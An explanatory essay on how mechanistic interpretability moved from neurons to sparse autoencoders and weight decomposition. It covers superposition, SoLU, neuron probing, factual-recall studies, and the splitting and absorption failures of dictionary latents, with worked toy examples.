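# How negative results moved mechanistic interpretability from neurons to parameter decomposition

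## What mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, and in what units

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers design the training process and choose the data, but nobody writes the procedure the network follows, which training produces as millions or billions of numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding a network, which is that a person can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

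Researchers usually try to explain a neural network by taking it apart and working out what each part does, but it is not obvious what counts as a part. They have worked with four main answers since about 2009 and have found evidence against each. It is less clear whether that evidence caused the moves from one answer to the next, or whether the moves were progress.

### A small transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a small one is enough to show what they contain. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with four layers and about 67 million weights on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The model takes up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives a probability for every possible next token.

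The weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. About 39 million of them form a table with a row of 768 numbers for each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary. The other 28 million are in 24 matrices, six per layer. Activations are numbers the network computes from its weights and a particular text, so they depend on the input.

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is". The network looks up each token's row in the table, which gives 768 numbers for "is" at the last position. These numbers are the initial value of the residual stream there. The residual stream is a running total kept at each position through the network, and each layer adds to it twice.

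The first addition comes from the attention heads, six in each layer. A head working at the position of "is" scores that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes 128-number summaries of the positions in those proportions. It converts the mixture back into 768 numbers and adds them to the stream. This can bring information about "France" to the position where the network has to predict "Paris". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes moving information between tokens as the fundamental action of a head. It also points out that which positions a head reads from is separable from what information it moves, because different matrices control the two.

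The second addition comes from the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which handles each position on its own. In this network it has 3,072 neurons. A neuron multiplies the 768 numbers in the stream by 768 weights of its own, sums the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a second set of 768 weights, scaled by that activation, to the stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the whole layer adds

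Σᵢ g(wᵢ · x) uᵢ

where x is the stream, g is the curve, wᵢ holds the weights with which neuron i reads the stream and uᵢ the weights with which it writes to it. After the fourth layer the network compares the final total with every row of the token table and turns the results into probabilities.

Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. As a result, the whole space can be rotated without changing the network's behavior, as long as every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. There is therefore little reason to expect any one of its 768 coordinates to mean anything. Rotating the 3,072 neurons, however, would change what the layer computes, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. This is a fair reason to have looked at neurons first.

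A property may still lie along a direction in the stream, meaning a fixed combination of the stream's coordinates. The reading along a direction is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. For example, in a stream with two dimensions instead of 768, the activations (3, 4) have a reading of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). They have a reading of 0 along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to it. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for "this text is in French", a reading of 5 means that property is strongly present.

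Reading the same activations along (1, 0) gives 3, although the French direction accounts for everything in them. This false signal is called interference. A feature is a property that the network itself represents or uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes any reading of a feature as the sum of that feature's own value, a contribution from every other active feature in proportion to its overlap with the one being read, and a remainder. Some overlap is unavoidable when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, because that many directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

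### Splitting, describing, testing

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps. In decomposition, researchers split the network into parts. In description, they propose what activates a part and how its activation affects the rest of the network. In validation, they test the proposal, for example by using it to predict what the network will do after they intervene on the part. If the prediction fails, the description may be wrong, or the part may have been a poor choice of unit.

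That second possibility is why the choice of part comes first. If a part does two unrelated jobs, any description of it as one thing will be false. This also affects the field's many attempts to trace circuits, the sets of connected parts behind a particular behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues single out flawed decomposition as perhaps the most important weakness of that work. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) keeps the three-step scheme but covers only decomposition, leaving the other two steps for separate treatment.

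If a model is divided into the wrong parts, describing those parts does not fix the division, partly because it is easy to find descriptions even for arbitrary parts. A common method is to collect the texts on which a part is most active and look for what they share. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the text sets for 25 of the model's own coordinates, 82% of the sets for 33 randomly chosen directions, and 14% of random sets of sentences. Shi and colleagues conclude from these numbers that a convincing description does not distinguish a coordinate of the model from a random direction.

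The two most extreme ways to split a network into parts are useless. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that one could call the whole network a single component and consider the decomposition finished. At the other extreme, a dictionary of directions with one entry for every example reproduces the data but explains nothing. Researchers look between these extremes for parts that are simple enough to describe, with only a few that matter on any one input. This approach assumes, as Bushnaq and colleagues say openly, that a network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise there would be no separate parts to find.

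Starting from a list of human concepts doesn't solve the problem either. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. It used a Fourier transform, whereas a person would use ordinary arithmetic. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect and would not have put it on a list of expected concepts.

### Ablation, linear probes and L0

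Ablation means switching off or replacing part of a network to see how the output changes. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues ablated a neuron that detected French text in each of two models. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by 8% in the model with 70 million weights and by 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion. So a neuron can detect French well and still have little effect on a larger model's predictions.

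The replacement value matters too. Setting a part to zero may push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so some researchers substitute the part's average value. Scores from the two methods are not comparable. Others copy in the value from another prompt. If copying a part's activations from "The capital of Italy is" into the run on "The capital of France is" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that part carries something about the country. The swap gives no information about what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

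A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a named property. Given the 768 activations at each of many positions and a label for each position, "French" or "not French", training finds the direction that best separates the two groups. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In a 2024 example from Karvonen and colleagues, recounted by Shi and colleagues, probes on a chess transformer with random, untrained weights scored 0.89 out of 1 at predicting castling rights, because castling rights correlate with the move number and with surface features of the game transcript. A low score is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since a nonlinear probe can sometimes recover what a linear one misses.

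L0 is the average number of parts active at one token position. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of their small transformer into simple pieces. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and the L0 was 205, or about 2% of them. A lower L0 leaves fewer parts to examine, but the parts then usually reproduce the network less accurately, so an L0 is of little use without a measure of that accuracy.

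These tools support claims of very different strength. Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, from weakest to most demanding. At the first level, a readout of the activations predicts the property better than a guess made without them. At the second, the readout meets a stated accuracy, and at the third, the method recovers the feature's actual direction. At the fourth, a reconstruction of the activations can replace the originals without changing the network's behaviour. At the fifth, intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route. At the sixth, the account correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. A successful probe supports claims at the first two levels, while ablation can support claims at the fifth. Shi and colleagues add that the levels do not form a logical chain, since a replacement may preserve everything the network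 does while computing it differently.

### Three kinds of negative result

Evidence against a unit of description (the kind of part researchers split a network into) comes as a proof, a counterexample in a trained network, or a comparison in which a simpler method performs better.

A proof holds for every network that meets its assumptions, so nobody has to train one to check. Principal component analysis, once a common way of finding directions in activations, returns at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, which is 768 for the small transformer's residual stream. If the stream represents 1,000 features, the method cannot give each its own direction, however much data or computing power is used. Whether a trained network does represent more features than it has dimensions is an empirical question that the proof does not answer. Proofs about toy cases call for the same caution,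 and Shi and colleagues attach notes to several formal results listing what each does not establish. One such result shows a fault that can occur in sparse autoencoders, which are models that rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. The result covers only one family of two-entry dictionaries, and it does not show that the best solution under the training objective has the fault.

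A counterexample is a case observed in a trained network, and one is enough to refute a claim about all cases. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent every concept as a direction, and Sharkey and colleagues report that it is false for some models. This does not refute the weak form, that networks represent some concepts as directions, which the success of linear probes supports. A single counterexample also doesn't show how common the exception is, and researchers may disagree about how to interpret it. Engels and colleagues reported that some language models arrange the months of the year in a circle within a plane of activation space, which looks like a feature that no single direction could capture. Prieto and colleagues have since produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, so the circle of months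 may not be a counterexample.

A lost comparison is a test in which a simpler method does a job better than the unit does. Sharkey and colleagues regard fair comparison with relevant baselines on real tasks as the highest standard for an interpretability tool, and they complain that such tests are uncommon. Karvonen and colleagues ran one on chess, where the true state of the board is known, so they could check how well the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary pick out facts about it. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. Probes are therefore the better choice for reading those facts off the network when labelled examples are available.

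The dictionaries' score still suggests that they had found something, since dictionaries trained on a network with random weights scored only 0.11. The probes also had the advantage of a label for every property, while the dictionaries had to find their entries without labels. Shi and colleagues note that comparisons of this sort measure performance in an application and do not by themselves determine whether a dictionary entry matches a feature of the network. On a second measure, which used the entries to reconstruct the board, the gap shrank to 0.85 against 0.98, and Karvonen and colleagues warned that a different reconstruction rule could change the qualitative result.

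A negative result may count against a unit or only against the current procedure for finding it, since a training method can return poor directions from a network that contains good ones. Proofs about a training objective and comparisons that a particular trained dictionary loses are especially open to the objection that only the procedure failed.

### Four units of description

The years below are those in which researchers proposed each unit for deep networks.

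- 2009: neurons. This is the date of the earliest single-neuron study that Sharkey and colleagues cite, by Erhan and colleagues.
- 2023: the latents, or dictionary entries, of sparse autoencoders, which Bricken and colleagues applied to a language model.
- 2024: the latents of transcoders, sparse models that imitate what an MLP layer does to its input, from Dunefsky and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues joined such latents into attribution graphs in 2025.
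- 2025: components of the weights, pieces that add up to the network's own parameters, from Braun and colleagues.

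## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Around 2020, researchers studying image-recognition networks found many neurons that each seemed to represent one thing, such as curves, dog heads or cars. Cammarata and colleagues made a thorough case for the curve detectors, devoting two papers to a handful of them and presenting seven lines of evidence, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues recount in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022).

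This suggested that researchers could explain a whole network by first working out what every neuron responds to, then reading the weights between neurons as rules. A large positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector, for example, would mean that wheels count as evidence for a car. Elhage and colleagues compare the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to its variables. Researchers need to know what the neurons connected by a weight stand for to understand the weight, just as a programmer needs to know what the variables in a line of code stand for to understand the line.

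Many neurons did not fit the plan because they responded to things that seem unrelated. One responded to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A weight leading out of this neuron might concern cats or cars, and researchers can't tell which from the weight alone. Elhage and colleagues find it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things together, though they don't rule out that a paw and the front of a car share some property nobody has thought of.

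Language models were harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues had explained small transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers, because such networks can be rewritten so that the intermediate activations drop out. This doesn't work with MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron. Despite a lot of effort, the team had made very little progress on the first MLP layer of any model. Other researchers told them of similar trouble, which they mention because such failures often go unpublished.

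### Two features in one number

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a layer can represent more features than it has neurons. A high-dimensional space has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular than directions that are exactly perpendicular. Features that share a layer in this way interfere with each other, but if they are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are seldom present together and interference is rare. A network may therefore perform better by representing the extra features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a network as a noisy simulation of a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

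Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible example, which has two features and one number. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The network keeps only their difference,

h = f₁ − f₂

and reads them back with a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The estimate of f₁ is ReLU(h), and the estimate of f₂ is ReLU(−h).

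| f₁ | f₂ | h | estimate of f₁ | estimate of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong, and it occurs with probability p². If p is 0.01, that is one input in 10,000. The readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% here and approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

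A linear probe on h does much worse than the ReLU, which recovers a feature almost perfectly. The two features, f₁ and f₂, are independent and have equal variance, so each contributes half the variance of h, and scaling or shifting h can't separate them. The best linear estimate therefore explains exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

The network could instead use the number only for f₁ and always output 0 for f₂. Its expected squared error would then be p, compared with 2p² when the features share the number, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.01 without sharing and 0.0002 with it.

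Models also learn the shared solution in training. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU models to represent two features with one number, and varied how rare the features were and how much the second one mattered. Depending on these settings, a model ignored the second feature, stored only that feature, or stored the two in opposite directions as above. The switch between outcomes was abrupt. With 20 features and five dimensions, a model without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. Superposition provably never helps in such a linear model. The ReLU model did the same when features were present all the time, and stored more of them as they became sparser.

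### Three features in a plane

Three features in two dimensions can point 120 degrees apart. The overlap between two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which here is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU removes the two negative readings, so the features are recovered exactly. If the first two features are both present with strength t, their readings are both t/2, half the true value. If all three are equally strong, they cancel and leave the same activations as an input with none of them, so no readout can tell the two inputs apart.

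Counting each pair of directions in both orders, the total squared overlap is 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. No other arrangement has less, because d directions of length one in m dimensions always have a total of at least

d(d − m)/m

and 3 × (3 − 2)/2 is 1.5. Pointing two features in opposite directions and giving the third an axis of its own, for example, makes the total 2.

The bound comes from the d × d matrix of overlaps between directions. Each direction has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the diagonal sums to d. The matrix has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, which also sum to d. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared overlaps, and it is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at m × (d/m)² = d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m for the squared overlaps between different directions.

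The toy models of Elhage and colleagues settled on this triangle, and also on opposite pairs, tetrahedra and pentagons, when they had to fit 400 equally important features into 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found this almost too elegant, suspected that it was partly peculiar to their toy model, and said it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks. Interference remains a practical concern, and *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats connections that exist only because features overlap as a central obstacle to explaining a model beyond single prompts.

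### How wide a layer has to be

Suppose a layer can represent d features in m dimensions, and k of them are active at once. If the features' directions are random, the largest overlap between any two is roughly √(log d / m). In the worst case, all the active features interfere with the same sign, and a linear readout picks up a false signal of about k√(log d / m). Keeping this signal below a fixed error ε requires a width m of about k² log d / ε².

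Choosing the directions more cleverly does not help much. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 proof by Garg and colleagues that, for a fixed error, a single linear map that reads back every combination of k active features out of d needs a width of at least the order of (k²/log k) × log(d/k). This minimum grows nearly quadratically with the number of features active at once, but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

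Sparse optimisation, which searches for a combination of few features that reproduces the activations, needs a much smaller width than a linear map. With suitable feature directions, such as random ones, a width of the order of k log(d/k) is enough, where k is the number of active features and d is the total number of features. Doubling the number of active features then roughly doubles the required width, whereas for a linear map it nearly quadruples it.

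Both results cover every combination of active features, including ones that would never occur in real text. A trained network may need less if its features rarely combine badly. The proofs also don't establish whether superposition is what makes a trained network's neurons polysemantic.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can also respond to unrelated features simply because the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. If two features each have their own neuron, their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron now responds to both features and is polysemantic. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and reversing the rotation recovers them completely. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether feature directions overlap and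 whether one decoder can still read the features back, and leave neurons out of the definition.

However, if a layer's neurons respond to far more features than there are neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

What researchers should do depends on which explanation is right. If the features are merely rotated, researchers should look for the set of axes on which each coordinate represents one feature. No such set exists if the features are in superposition, and Elhage and colleagues, in the softmax paper, call the search for one in that case "fundamentally the wrong framing". The toy models could not settle which explanation holds for real language models, so answering that required experiments on real models.

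### Training a network to have clearer neurons

One response was to train the problem away. In *Softmax Linear Units*, which came out in June 2022, a few months before the toy models, Elhage and colleagues replaced the curve in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's inputs into positive proportions that sum to one, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. Multiplying each input by its proportion leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This weakens a feature spread over many neurons much more than a feature with its own neuron, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training.

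On its own, the change reduced performance about as much as making the model 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size, and the drop in performance disappeared.

Elhage and colleagues compared the new neurons with ordinary ones in models of five sizes, the largest with 64 layers and about 50 billion weights. Some of the authors looked at 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind each was. They had one to two minutes per neuron to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they managed this for about 60% of the new neurons and 35% of the ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain shrank, but one of their guesses was that larger models have subtler neurons, which evaluators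 are less likely to identify in two minutes.

The clearer neurons were useful for exploring the model. Three neurons in early layers responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. A neuron in a later layer responded to numbers only when they were counts of people.

But LayerNorm had probably allowed superposition to return. If SoLU shrinks a whole pattern because it is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm scales the pattern up again. To check, one author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that appeared to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the neuron's weaker activations were much more likely to occur on unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded. Elhage and colleagues suspected that small activations now represented many features, which anyone who looked only at the SoLU values before LayerNorm would miss.

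At the time, the researchers still considered the new neurons a net gain, because people could understand more of them. Performance had recovered as soon as superposition was possible again, and they considered this the first real evidence for the superposition hypothesis, though only circumstantial. They later lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron's strongest activations turned out to be a poor guide to whether it responds to only one thing across all its activations, at least when someone designs networks to do well on that test.

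### Looking for superposition in ordinary models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, without changing their architecture. They trained linear probes to detect over 100 properties, limiting each probe to at most k neurons in a layer. If a probe can detect a property from one neuron, the property may have its own neuron, but if the probe needs several, the property may be spread across them.

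Researchers searched early layers for neurons that respond to 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", but not to either word without the other. Many single neurons did almost perfectly on this test. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired for large numbers of unrelated phrases. One responded to "prime factors" and "International Coven", among many others. In a collection of ten billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated this neuron most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at those 20 would have taken it for a detector of German words.

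Gurnee and colleagues found three polysemantic neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated the phrase "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. They believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. Phrases are well suited to superposition because the code h = f₁ − f₂ fails only when both features are present, and only one two-word phrase can end at any position in a text.

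A probe that needs several neurons can also mislead, because those neurons may not be in superposition. If a model had a separate neuron for each sport, a probe for "athlete" would need all of them. A probe for "living female soccer player" might similarly need three neurons, one for each part of the description. Gurnee and colleagues could identify the first kind of case by checking whether the neurons are ever active together, but this check doesn't work for the second.

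The middle layers did contain neurons that seemed to have one job, such as detecting French, code in the programming language Go, or patent documents. Ablating a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. It hardly affected the loss on other text. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to explain a large model one neuron at a time, because there are many more neurons to describe and each correct description accounts for less of what the model does.

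Gurnee and colleagues also stressed how hard it is to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. The French neuron fired on French names in non-French text. If a neuron responds to something else rarely enough, a random sample or an average will not show it. Another neuron picked out the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section titles.

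### An attempt to explain factual recall

The most determined attempt to explain superposition neuron by neuron was *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five posts that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2023. The team chose factual recall because there are always more facts to learn, so a model benefits from packing them tightly. They studied how a model with 2.8 billion weights recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They narrowed the mechanism down to five MLP layers, which take in the first name and surname and give the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

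Adding up evidence from the first and last names is not enough to identify a basketball player. Suppose a linear readout gives high basketball scores to "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan". "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" contain the same four names, so their scores have the same total, and at least one of them must also be high. The model therefore has to detect the combination of names. One neuron could do this, since ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) is 1 if both names are present and 0 otherwise.

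The simplest hypothesis was that many such neurons work side by side, each recognising certain full names and supplying everything the model knows about those people. The team at Google DeepMind put this to three tests, and it failed them all:

- Cutting the connections between the five layers should have made no difference. It clearly lowered performance, so later layers were building on earlier ones.
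- A neuron that matters for one fact about Michael Jordan should matter for the others. Across nine facts, the effects of ablating each neuron were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts that were both years.
- The neurons that feed the answer should detect the combination of names themselves. For the median neuron, only about 23% of the effect arose there, and earlier layers had produced the rest.

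The team then considered a two-stage process in which the first layers scramble each full name into a code unlike any other name's, and later layers look the code up. Under this process, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance until the lookup begins, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A looser version, with some scrambling and some lookup in the same layers, fitted the evidence, but it would also have fitted many other results, and the team admitted that it was extremely hard to falsify.

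One neuron did have a recognisable role. It distinguished baseball players from the other athletes with a score of 89%, where chance is 50%. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. But it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader commented on the post that firing on "goal" made sense, because the word is evidence against American football, which the neuron also suppresses. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic therefore depends partly on whether someone can think of an explanation that connects the things it responds to.

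### Giving up on neurons

Nanda and colleagues stopped after six or seven months of full-time work and concluded that they had mostly failed. They advised others to treat these early layers as a lookup table and to study how the model represents and uses the layers' output, with tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. They also took the result as evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering everything in a model.

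It is less clear how much the failure counts against neurons in particular. Nanda and colleagues pointed out that memorised facts have almost no structure for an explanation to use, since knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help predict George Brett's. Any other unit of description might have done as badly. The researchers also had only 1,500 facts from which to work out what five layers of about 10,000 neurons each were doing. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) still describes the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear.

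*Fact Finding* cannot have started the move away from neurons either, because Bricken and colleagues had published their sparse autoencoder for a language model before the posts appeared. The results of 2022 are more likely to have started it. In the softmax paper, Elhage and colleagues considered either training networks with less superposition or finding the features in spite of it. They tried the first because they expected it to be easier, but the network still appeared to pass features in superposition through LayerNorm.

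If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, as superposition holds, then a list of its parts has to be longer than the list of its neurons. Researchers who accepted superposition in 2023 therefore set out to learn such a list from the activations. The case against neurons was never complete, though, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

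## Sparse autoencoder features that split, disappear and change between runs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, called a latent, corresponds to a feature of the network, but training doesn't check this.

### From an activation to a few latents

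Let x be the activations at one layer and one token position, such as the 768 numbers in a small transformer's residual stream. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard method, which follows the 2023 design of Bricken and colleagues. An encoder first gives every latent a value:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

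E has one row of weights per latent. The vector c has one number per latent, which shifts how closely x must match the row before the latent becomes active. Most values should come out as zero. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its value:

x̂ = Dz + b

The columns of D are the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

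over a large collection of activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, and researchers choose its weight λ.

In the earlier example, three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Suppose the dictionary consists of their directions, and b and c are zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the latents are 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns twice the first direction, which is the original activation, and the penalty is 2λ.

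Without the sparsity penalty, a useless dictionary would score as well as a useful one. For example, a dictionary with two latents for each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values, can reconstruct any activation perfectly. In a residual stream with 768 coordinates, about 768 of the 1,536 latents would be active at every position, and they would explain no more than the coordinates do.

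The penalty also makes the values of active latents too small, an effect called shrinkage. If a latent's correct value is t and the SAE gives it the value z, its part of the loss is (t − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = t − λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 comes back as 2.5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues fixed this by using one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their values, and applying the penalty only to the first. Their gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents to achieve similar reconstruction quality. Human raters found the gated latents slightly easier to interpret than the old ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

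Later designs control sparsity in other ways:

- TopK keeps the k largest values at each position and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK applies the same budget to a whole batch of positions, so that some can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to rebuild the activation alone.

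### What the dictionaries found

In 2023, Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. trained SAEs on small language models and found latents for concepts including DNA sequences and legal terminology (recounted in Korznikov, Galichin et al., *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had about 34 million latents. Some latents responded to sycophancy, deception or security holes in code. When the researchers fixed the value of a chosen latent, the model's output changed as the latent's label suggested. Shi and colleagues point out that these were selected successes, for which Templeton's team had tuned the strength of the intervention by hand. Templeton and colleagues expected a complete set of the model's features to be orders of magnitude larger than their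 dictionaries.

The same year, Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Training them took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The release let outside researchers study the same latents, and many of the failures described below come from work on Gemma.

Marks and colleagues compared latents with neurons on subject-verb agreement in a model with 70 million weights. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's behaviour on the task, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This is good evidence that latents were the more compact unit, although the circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and scored only 0.21 for reproducing the behaviour.

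### One feature, many latents

A larger dictionary often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, found that a latent for apostrophes split into latents for apostrophes in particular contexts, which they interpreted as finer units. The network may distinguish these contexts, but the latent may also split just because that lowers the training loss.

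In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reproduced splitting in a toy case where the correct number of latents is two. The data are points in 100 dimensions, half scattered evenly around one centre and half around another. According to Shi and colleagues, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower training loss on these data than the best two-latent dictionary, for every penalty weight up to about 7.

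This happens because two latents can only produce points in a plane. The scatter in the other 98 dimensions counts as error, and 1,000 directions can reconstruct some of it. The comparison already assumes unlimited data, so more would not help.

Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". One property that matters here is whether the repeated name comes first or second. Although this property has only two values, their SAEs spread it over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the split latents have different functions.

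In the same experiments, Makelov and colleagues found a problem they call occlusion. If two properties both matter for the task but one has slightly larger activations, the SAE tends to learn latents only for that one.

Dictionaries that are too small fail in the opposite way, by merging features that tend to occur together. Forcing too few latents to be active has a similar effect, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that many commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. No setting of width or sparsity is certain to avoid both kinds of error, and researchers can't easily tell which error they are seeing without knowing the true features.

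### A latent that goes silent

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. A latent appears to represent a general property but is inactive on some inputs with that property, because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin and colleagues showed how absorption can lower the training loss, using a construction that Shi and colleagues set out with two features.

Suppose feature 1 is "this word starts with S" and feature 2 is "this word is 'short'", so feature 2 never occurs without feature 1. Their directions, w₁ and w₂, are at right angles and have length one. The activation is w₁ + w₂ for "short", w₁ for any other word that starts with S, and 0 for all other words.

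The dictionary has two latents and a setting δ between 0 and 1. Latent 1 reads along w₁ − δw₂ and writes w₁. Latent 2 reads along w₂ and writes w₂ + δw₁. On an ordinary S word, latent 1 has the value 1 and latent 2 has the value 0, so the output is w₁, which is correct. On "short", latent 1 has the value 1 − δ and latent 2 has the value 1. The output is

(1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂

which is also correct, whatever δ is. The average penalty, however, is

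p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability of "short" and p₁₀ that of any other S word. With p₁₁ = 0.2 and p₁₀ = 0.3, it falls as δ rises:

| δ | latent 1 on "short" | latent 2 on "short" | squared error | average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The latents match the features at δ = 0. The loss is lowest at δ = 1, where latent 1, the latent for S words, does not activate on "short". Someone who labelled latent 1 from its most active examples would still write "words that start with S", and all of those examples would fit the label.

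The construction lets the direction of latent 2 grow longer than one, which SAE training normally prevents. Keeping the length at one doesn't fix the problem, because latent 2 then needs the value √2 at δ = 1 and the penalty is about 0.58, still well below 0.7. Counting active latents instead of adding up their values doesn't fix it either, because the average count falls from 0.7 for any δ below 1 to 0.5 at δ = 1.

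The two directions are at right angles, so superposition does not cause the fault. A sparsity penalty and one feature that implies another are enough to produce it. The calculation covers only this one form, so the best possible dictionary may still not absorb features.

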